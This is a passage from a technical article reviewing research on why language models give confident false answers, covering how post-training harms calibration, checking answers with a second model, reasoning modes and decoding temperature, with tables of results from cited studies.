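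A model that knows the answer can also be wrong without being certain. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of the tuned models' false answers, the right answer had substantial probability, summed over all its wordings, when the model began a wrong one. This share rose with model size. In these cases, a different draw from the same distribution could have produced the right answer.

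### Where confident errors come from

A model may be wrong, sure and consistent because its training text contains a misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions, or biases from tuning, may explain self-consistent errors, but they didn't test this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that when several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A falsehood in text that all the models were trained on could explain this, but so could a wrong option that looks plausible.

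A model can also answer a more familiar question instead of the one asked, as one of the replies to kingstnap suggested. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). They trained models on pairs of artificial statements that shared most of their tokens but ended differently, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". One type of statement appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other, and the researchers measured how often the model gave the rarer statement the common one's ending, such as "Happy Groundhog Year".

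The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 added as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. It also rose when the shared part of the prompt was longer and when the model was larger. All the training statements were true, so this kind of error can occur without false data. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the errors occurred but not how certain the models were, so the experiment supports only part of the claim in the reply.

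The same thing seems to happen in large commercial models. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box was to be alive. It correctly answered 0%. When the prompt described the experiment at greater length but still said that the cat was dead, GPT-4o answered 50%, the usual answer for the original thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

A third possible cause is an association that holds for most cases but not for the one in question. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They trained small models on half of the people, then tested whether several scores could be used to distinguish right answers about those people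 from answers about people who weren't in the training data, created by changing middle names.

At ρ = 0, a surname is no clue to birthplace, and an ideal model's distribution for a stranger is flat, as kingstnap expects. With 200 possible birthplaces, its entropy would be 7.6 bits. At ρ = 0.9, one birthplace would have 90% of the probability, and the entropy would be only 1.2 bits. In the experiment, the AUROC of most scores fell sharply as ρ rose. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about strangers. The models gave that answer less often at higher values of ρ, and larger models, with up to a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

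Wang and colleagues counted every birthplace given for a stranger as false, because the strangers did not exist. For real people from the same population, a guess based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, so a confidence of 90% would be justified. The experiment therefore shows that these scores can't distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess. Among real people, such guesses would be confident falsehoods only for those who don't fit the pattern. The study's theorem about a simplified type of model has the same limitation. It shows that the model stays confident about unseen cases where a pattern holds, but in that setting the pattern is right 99% of the time.

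Wang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, including GPT-5, using the factual questions in SimpleQA. As a stand-in for ρ, they measured how often Wikipedia articles mention the things named in the question together with those named in the model's answer. When these links were stronger, stated confidence was higher and ten sampled answers agreed more. In two smaller models, the scores also became worse at finding errors as the links grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest links. For example, when asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which is strongly linked with computer scientists. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

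This effect depends on the subject. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who performed certain songs. When the models were wrong, they were more confident in performers that Wikipedia often mentions with the song (rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.66). For the birthplaces of basketball players, the correlations were close to zero in all three models tested. Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but this is less well supported. It was true of about 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the dataset, and chance alone would give about half.

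Errors from association are also more common for well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the questions put to Llama 3 8B by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Association accounted for about 1% of the false answers on the least viewed subjects and 29% on the most viewed. kingstnap's example of an unknown person's birthday belongs with the least viewed subjects, where a flat distribution is more plausible.

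### Checking with a second model

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors if it doesn't make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, trained a probe on its activations, and combined the result with the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 on SciQ and from 0.79 to 0.85 on TriviaQA.

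Larger second models helped more. With answers from Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 with another Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Adding a model with at least 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with Qwen and 0.879 with Llama.

Simpler comparisons between models also work to some extent. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) predicted errors from the token probabilities that a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On MMLU, this worked better than using the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs of models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers with the least uncertainty within the answering model. Even there, disagreement with other models was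 higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The 9.6% figure may make second models look more independent than they are. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5 14B and probably answers many of the questions correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and did so more often when both models were accurate overall. Both findings can be true because a second model may seldom get the same questions wrong but still tend to give the same wrong answer when it does.

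Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so for about 14% of all questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing a second model from a different family avoids this problem. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r. The share of false claims that both accept is then

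p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, 2.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 2.9% when the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations across and within model families, respectively, using one type of probe on 15 models. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two models from the same family. With another type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families. A second model's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as its family.

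Asking models about opposite claims can reveal some of their shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share at least one error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed 30 to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, because models that accept the false claim and reject the true one don't contradict themselves.

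## What does post-training do to the probabilities?

Most of the evidence for near-certain errors comes from tuned models, and an early result from GPT-4 suggested that tuning might be responsible. In 2023, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options of MMLU questions before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between probability and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from less than one percentage point to about seven. One reply to kingstnap said this was to be expected because the later training no longer aims to model text.

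### What rewards do to a distribution

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the replies in example conversations. This stage still uses log loss, so the probabilities estimate which text comes next. Developers then train the model on preferences or rewards. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the resulting distribution a policy, because it determines how often the model gives each answer. A high probability now means that similar answers scored well in training, though such answers can still be false.

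Rewarding a model only for true answers still changes its output probabilities. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If the model gives A with probability q, it earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points on average, which is 0.58 at q = 0.7 and 0.70 at q = 1. Log loss would be lowest at q = 0.7, but the average reward is highest when the model always answers A, even though A is false 30% of the time.

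Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y and r(y) is its average reward. With starting probabilities of 70% and 30%, A ends up with 78% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

In kingstnap's birthday example, every date has the same average reward, 1/365. The reward therefore doesn't push the model toward any one date, but unlike log loss, it also doesn't penalize a model that always answers 1 January. Whether the distribution stays flat depends on the penalty and on what else the reward favors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that reward models, which developers train to score answers, often favor confident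 responses whether or not they are right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes aligned models' poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model neglects less preferred answers that might be correct.

If the change in training objective is what harms calibration, supervised fine-tuning should harm it less than training on preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made confidence less reliable.

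### Calibration before and after tuning

A tuned model normally receives questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the training or the format causes the miscalibration. They gave MMLU questions to six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing each in three conditions: the base version, the tuned version without the chat format, and the tuned version with it.

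All six tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions. On average, tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027 to the ECE. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, tuning raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

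The format matters more when a model judges an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the ECE was 10 points higher. A developer can therefore improve calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it.

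Post-training does not always make the probabilities less reliable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their base versions with all three of its methods for measuring uncertainty. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after tuning. For the Qwen3 family, at least, the result seems to depend on the prompts or on how researchers measure confidence.

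### Confident errors on factual questions

ECE can rise because a model is somewhat overconfident everywhere or because it gives some false answers near-certain probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the near-certain errors. They asked the base and tuned versions of five models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, using greedy decoding. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and called an error confident if this was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

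The table gives their main results. The shares of confident answers that were wrong follow from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
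| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of the increase occurred because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall, including right ones. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, by a factor of 3 to 10. In one example, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. (The capital is Regina.)

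About 5 to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with under 1% for the base models. The rest were below 0.95, but that gives kingstnap only limited support, since a confidence of 0.9 is also far from a flat distribution.

Averaging over tokens makes answers look more certain than they are. Suppose a name has four tokens, the first with a probability of 82% and the rest with nearly 100% because they only complete the name. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the fourth root of 0.82, about 95%, so a false name would count as a confident error even though the model would write something else 18% of the time. An error rate of 11% among answers counted as confident this way therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. But the base models had lower error rates on the same measure, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase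 after tuning unless the tuned models' answers were much longer.

The exact factors are unreliable, because Huang and colleagues give different counts for the same models in different tables. In one table, tuned Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors and its base version makes 50, a 35-fold increase. In another, the counts are 924 and 92, a 10-fold increase. Tuning also lowers accuracy in their main comparison but raises it in a breakdown by dataset. Confident errors increase in every version of the comparison, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

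### Weights or chat format?

Huang and colleagues also tested tuned models without the chat format, giving them only "Q:", the question and "A:". The table shows the number of confident errors in each condition.

| Model | Base version | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their numbers don't support this well, because removing the format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama.

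The base models' prompts also included two solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a name, but the tuned models without the chat format saw neither. Those tuned models may therefore have written longer or differently worded answers, which would change the average probability per token. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoid this problem in their MMLU test, where every answer is one letter, and they attribute most of the damage to the training. Both the weights and the format seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

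### Which stage of tuning adds the confidence?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of post-training. Huang and colleagues used such copies to follow Llama 3.1 8B through Tülu 3, a public training recipe that ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
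|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 5.2 bits |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 4.1 bits |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 2.8 bits |

Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length explains little of this. DPO added more confident errors than any other stage, but supervised fine-tuning had already quadrupled them, which suggests that log loss doesn't always protect calibration. Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to a loss that treats a single token as correct at each step, but base training uses the same loss. Overfitting is another possible cause, since a low loss on the tuning examples doesn't guarantee calibration on other questions. *Know When You're Wrong* found an improvement after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the choice of examples matters too.

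A second series, based on Mistral 7B, shows that the measure can mislead when answer length changes. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The supervised model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and the many possible wordings lowered the average probability. When Huang and colleagues reduced the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80, the supervised model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341.

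They also report that this series' first-token entropy fell at every stage, and they regard this measure as free of the length problem. Wording may still affect it, though. A tuned model that starts most replies with "The" has low first-token entropy whether or not it knows the answer. The Llama series is better evidence because its answers stayed short.

### What happens when the sampler tries again?

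Huang and colleagues tested whether drawing again would correct the confident errors. They took 1,000 of these errors from tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B and drew ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 0.7, 68% of Mistral's errors and 72% of Qwen's recurred, compared with 44% and 50% at a temperature of 1. Even at the higher temperature, the right answer appeared in only 12% of cases for Mistral and 11% for Qwen.

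Most of these are therefore close to self-consistent errors. The right answer was often far down the list of candidates. In Mistral's confident errors on PopQA, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 42. On TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects, the median rank was 6.

Repeated sampling also became much less useful for detecting errors after tuning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models but only 0.51 for the tuned ones. The entropy of the output distribution still helped somewhat, even among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. It distinguished right from wrong answers in this group with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. Withholding the fifth of Mistral's confident answers with the highest entropy would raise the accuracy of the answers given from about 75% to 78%.

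### Where in the network does the confidence appear?

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the output head turns the last layer's activations into logits. Researchers can also apply the head to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens they favor, a method called the logit lens. Huang and colleagues used it on answers whose final confidence was at least 0.95. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the two highest logits stayed close to zero until about layer 26, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. With only two candidate tokens, a gap of 4 means probabilities of 98% and 2%.

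Confident right answers followed almost the same path, so the late rise does not show that an answer is false. The base model's few confident errors also followed it, so tuning did not create the rise, but tuning made it happen on many more questions that the model got wrong. Huang and colleagues write that overconfidence emerges strictly in late layers, but they also report that the tuned model's entropy was already far below the base model's at layer 16, so tuning seems to change the middle of the network too.

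### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. These models are hard to compare with others because they also differ in size, data and tuning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Because those weights are already tuned in both modes, the comparison shows how reasoning affects the answers but not how training changed the weights.

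The models answered each question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. Althoubi then measured how likely two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were to be identical. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15 and 20, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.40.

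The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. MATH-500 and AMC are sets of math problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. A question counts as mostly wrong if fewer than half of its usable answers were right.

| Benchmark | C, reasoning on | C, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
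| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 21.4% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all five cases, and the same was true in all five for the larger model. On the math benchmarks, reasoning also reduced the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. On the multiple-choice tests, the answers covered all the options in both modes, but with reasoning the wrong answers were concentrated on fewer of them.

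Reasoning may solve the easier questions, leaving errors that come from harder ones, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but C was higher with reasoning on in the other nine. The main evidence is this consistent direction, since only three of the nine 95% intervals for the individual differences exclude zero. The ten comparisons also come from just two models.

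Reasoning also reduces the number of questions the model gets wrong, which matters more to a user. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers to 25 problems with reasoning on and to 117 with it off. Multiplying these counts by C gives the expected number of problems on which two randomly chosen wrong answers agree, about 13 with reasoning and 44 without. On GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 77 with reasoning and 88 without. So with reasoning on, a wrong answer is more likely to recur, but fewer questions have recurring wrong answers.

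Agreement between samples also remained a good sign of correctness. For the smaller model on MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with reasoning off. On the other four benchmarks together, the AUROC was 0.81 with reasoning on and 0.87 with it off.

### Answer probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Reasoning changes what the probability of the answer's tokens measures, because the model computes that probability after generating the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 12 in half of its attempts at a problem and to 15 in the other half. In each attempt, the model may give the number it reasoned to a probability of 99%. Each answer has a probability of about 50% over many attempts, but the distribution at the answer token shows near-certainty every time, because the uncertainty is spread over earlier choices in the reasoning.

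Althoubi found a sign of this when combining six confidence signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer's log probability had a weight of +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. Althoubi interprets this as a reversal, with higher probability predicting a correct answer when reasoning is off and an error when it is on. The probability may show how firmly the reasoning settled on an answer, and settling firmly is a bad sign when the answer is wrong.

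This result is weaker than it sounds because each weight shows only what the log probability adds once the other five signals, including agreement between samples, are known. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that more probable answers are more often wrong overall. The weights also come from a single fit per model with no error margins, and for the 32-billion-parameter model they were negative in both modes. Still, the log probability had a negative weight in all four reasoning models that Althoubi tested, so a threshold chosen without reasoning may not work with reasoning.

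### Training that preserves or restores calibration

Several groups have shown that training can limit or reverse the damage to calibration if calibration is one of its aims. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration.

Huang and colleagues changed DPO. Its loss for one pair of answers is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and Δ measures how much more the training has raised the log probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so there is no point at which training stops pushing the two apart. In the modified version, a pair no longer affects training once βΔ reaches a cap of

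M = M₀ exp(−γH / ln |V|),

where H is the entropy of the starting model's first token in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and 1.4 when its distribution is completely flat. The model can therefore gain less confidence on questions where it started out unsure.

They trained the already tuned Mistral 7B with both versions of DPO. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors.

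| Passes over the training data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The reduction was only 2.4% after one pass and peaked at 35% after eight. The cap mainly prevents the extra damage from prolonged training, and it left most of the confident errors from earlier tuning in place. Calibration still worsened with the cap, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 under ordinary DPO. On Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO did not cause the same growth in confidence, the cap made almost no difference.

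Repairing calibration after preference training has produced larger improvements. Xiao and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DPO had made overconfident and greatly reduced the overconfidence by training it further with two losses, one for answering questions and one that penalizes calibration error. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs after reinforcement learning. It also reports that a system that looked up information only when the model's confidence was low got 95% of the possible accuracy gain on TriviaQA with 58% of the lookups.

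Rewards can train a model to be calibrated if they depend on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a model states a confidence c with each answer and loses (1 − c)² points if the answer is right and c² points if it is wrong. If 70% of its answers are right, its average loss is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c². This is 0.21 at c = 0.7 and 0.30 at c = 1, so the model loses more points by claiming certainty than by stating the true frequency.

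In a related experiment that Althoubi describes, Hao Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to state confidence that matches a score based on their sampled answers. Across six benchmarks, the average ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4%, and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.67. These figures are for the confidence that the models state in words or numbers, so they don't show that the token probabilities improved.

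Some models can be recalibrated without retraining. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's probabilities to correct those of a tuned model, without needing the right answers. The base model can be smaller than the tuned one and come from another company. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, the ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. However, a lower ECE doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find.

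## Which false answers does the choice of token produce?

Some false answers depend on which tokens the sampler picks from the model's probabilities. The model may give the right answer the highest probability, but the sampler can still miss it through an unlucky draw or because it picks one token at a time. Sometimes no answer is clearly more probable than the rest, so the sampler's pick is a guess. Many other false answers occur because the model gives the falsehood the highest probability, and these don't come from the sampler.

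A researcher who knows the right answer can tell these cases apart by asking the question again under different rules.

| Cause of the false answer | Greedy decoding gives | Many draws at temperature 1 give |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | the right answer | the right answer most often |
| Choosing one token at a time | a false answer | the right answer most often |
| No favored answer | the right answer only by luck | many different answers |
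| Model favors a falsehood | a false answer | the same false answer most often |

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of the last row. In 210 answers to a question where the user should drive, a model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer to all five versions of the prompt, with and without extended reasoning, and most of the other answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Random sampling therefore had little to do with the error.

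### Unlucky draws

Suppose a model lists 20 independent facts and gives the right version of each a 90% probability. Sampling at temperature 1 gets all 20 right 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the average list contains two errors. Greedy decoding gets all 20 right every time, because each right answer is the most probable one.

That last condition is hard to meet. If a calibrated model assigns 90% probability to its top answer on each of the 20 facts, one top answer in ten is false, so greedy decoding also gets the whole list right only 12% of the time. Random sampling gets it right about 2% of the time if each fact has one alternative answer, because it also misses some of the top answers that are true.

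Real errors are not independent either. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, use the same formula for industrial documents and warn that a model that misreads a requirement early tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is 8% after a correct item and 28% after a wrong one. The average error rate can still be 10%, but 18% of the lists have no errors instead of 12%, and the rest have more errors on average.

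If the chance of picking a bad token is just 0.1% at each step, a 500-token answer still has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

High temperatures make bad tokens much more likely, because a vocabulary contains so many of them. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90%, one wrong answer has 9%, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the sampler takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. The right token's weight becomes 0.95, and each irrelevant token's weight becomes 0.001, for a total of 10. After rescaling, the right token's probability is about 8%, and the irrelevant tokens have 89% between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the right token's probability would instead rise to 99%.

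### Accuracy at different temperatures

If unlucky draws caused many false answers, greedy decoding would be clearly more accurate than random sampling. Two recent experiments found only small differences in accuracy between temperatures of 0 (greedy decoding) and 1.

*MemoReason* (2026) tests how well models reason about information in the prompt, and compares questions about real facts with questions about invented ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests recall without documents, using 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer fails if it gives neither documented version or includes an incorrect one, so saying "I don't know" also counts as a failure. The table gives the share of failed answers, using only the real-fact questions for *MemoReason*.

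| Model | Test | Failed at temperature 0 | Failed at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | *MemoReason* | 30.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Pan and colleagues | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Pan and colleagues | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Pan and colleagues | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Pan and colleagues | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Greedy decoding reduced failures in four of the five models. The largest reduction was 1.4 percentage points, in GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 6% of that model's failures. GPT-OSS-120B ran without truncation in this study. The Qwen and Gemma models normally ran with top-k and top-p truncation, which would already have removed the least probable tokens.

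These figures show only the net effect, because greedy decoding removes some errors and adds others. In the earlier example, a random draw gives an answer other than the Volga, which is correct, 42 times in 100. But it gives Canberra, also correct, 21 times in 100, although the model's most probable answer is Sydney. On a test with two questions like the second for every one like the first, greedy decoding and random sampling would each get a third of the answers right. About a fifth of the random sampler's errors would still be on questions where the most probable answer was correct.

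A calibrated model with the river question's probabilities would gain 18 points from greedy decoding. A gain of only one point suggests either that one answer to most questions has nearly all the probability, or that the most probable answer is often false. The models in Pan and colleagues' test also reasoned before answering, so different draws may have led to the same final answer.

The ranking is similar for questions about images. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compared greedy decoding with several forms of random sampling on three models and three tests. Sampling scored higher only once, with 35.7% against 34.8%, even though the researchers tried various settings for each sampling method. Accuracy fell rapidly as the temperature rose.

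Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report much larger losses in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They asked five tuned models factual questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with ten answers per question at each setting. Accuracy fell steadily, and the smaller Llama models lost over 60% of it in some cases. But they kept only questions the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so its accuracy could only fall. The experiment measures how easily sampling can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it leaves out questions where sampling might correct a wrong answer. Its upper temperatures are also in the range where irrelevant tokens can dominate the output.

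They also recorded the temperature at which each answer "broke", meaning that fewer than half of the ten attempts were right. Answers with higher entropy at temperature 0 tended to break sooner, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that they calculated entropy from only the ten most probable tokens, while the sampler at high temperatures draws mostly from the other tokens.

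### Answers from documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 35 open-weight models on questions about generated documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With documents totaling 32,000 tokens, the typical difference between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

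Roig's results don't show that a higher temperature generally reduces fabrication. Some questions were about people or things that were not in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig tested temperature 0 and three higher temperatures, and one of the higher three had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations, or 53%. On that basis, Roig reports that higher temperatures reduced fabrication for the majority of models. But if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in the other 42 combinations, nearly twice as many as expected by chance.

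Roig's evidence that greedy decoding causes endless repetition is better. With documents of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, almost every model that got stuck in such loops did so most often at temperature 0 and least often at 1. The largest difference was 48-fold. A random draw can break a loop by picking a less probable token, which greedy decoding never does.

### Choosing one token at a time

Greedy decoding can also miss an answer that the model favors, if the answer's probability is divided among several first tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for this by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a correct answer:

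P_mass = Σ p(v), summed over every token v that begins an accepted name for the answer.

The accepted names came from the answer key. Including versions with different capitalization and spacing usually gave 12 to 20 possible first tokens.

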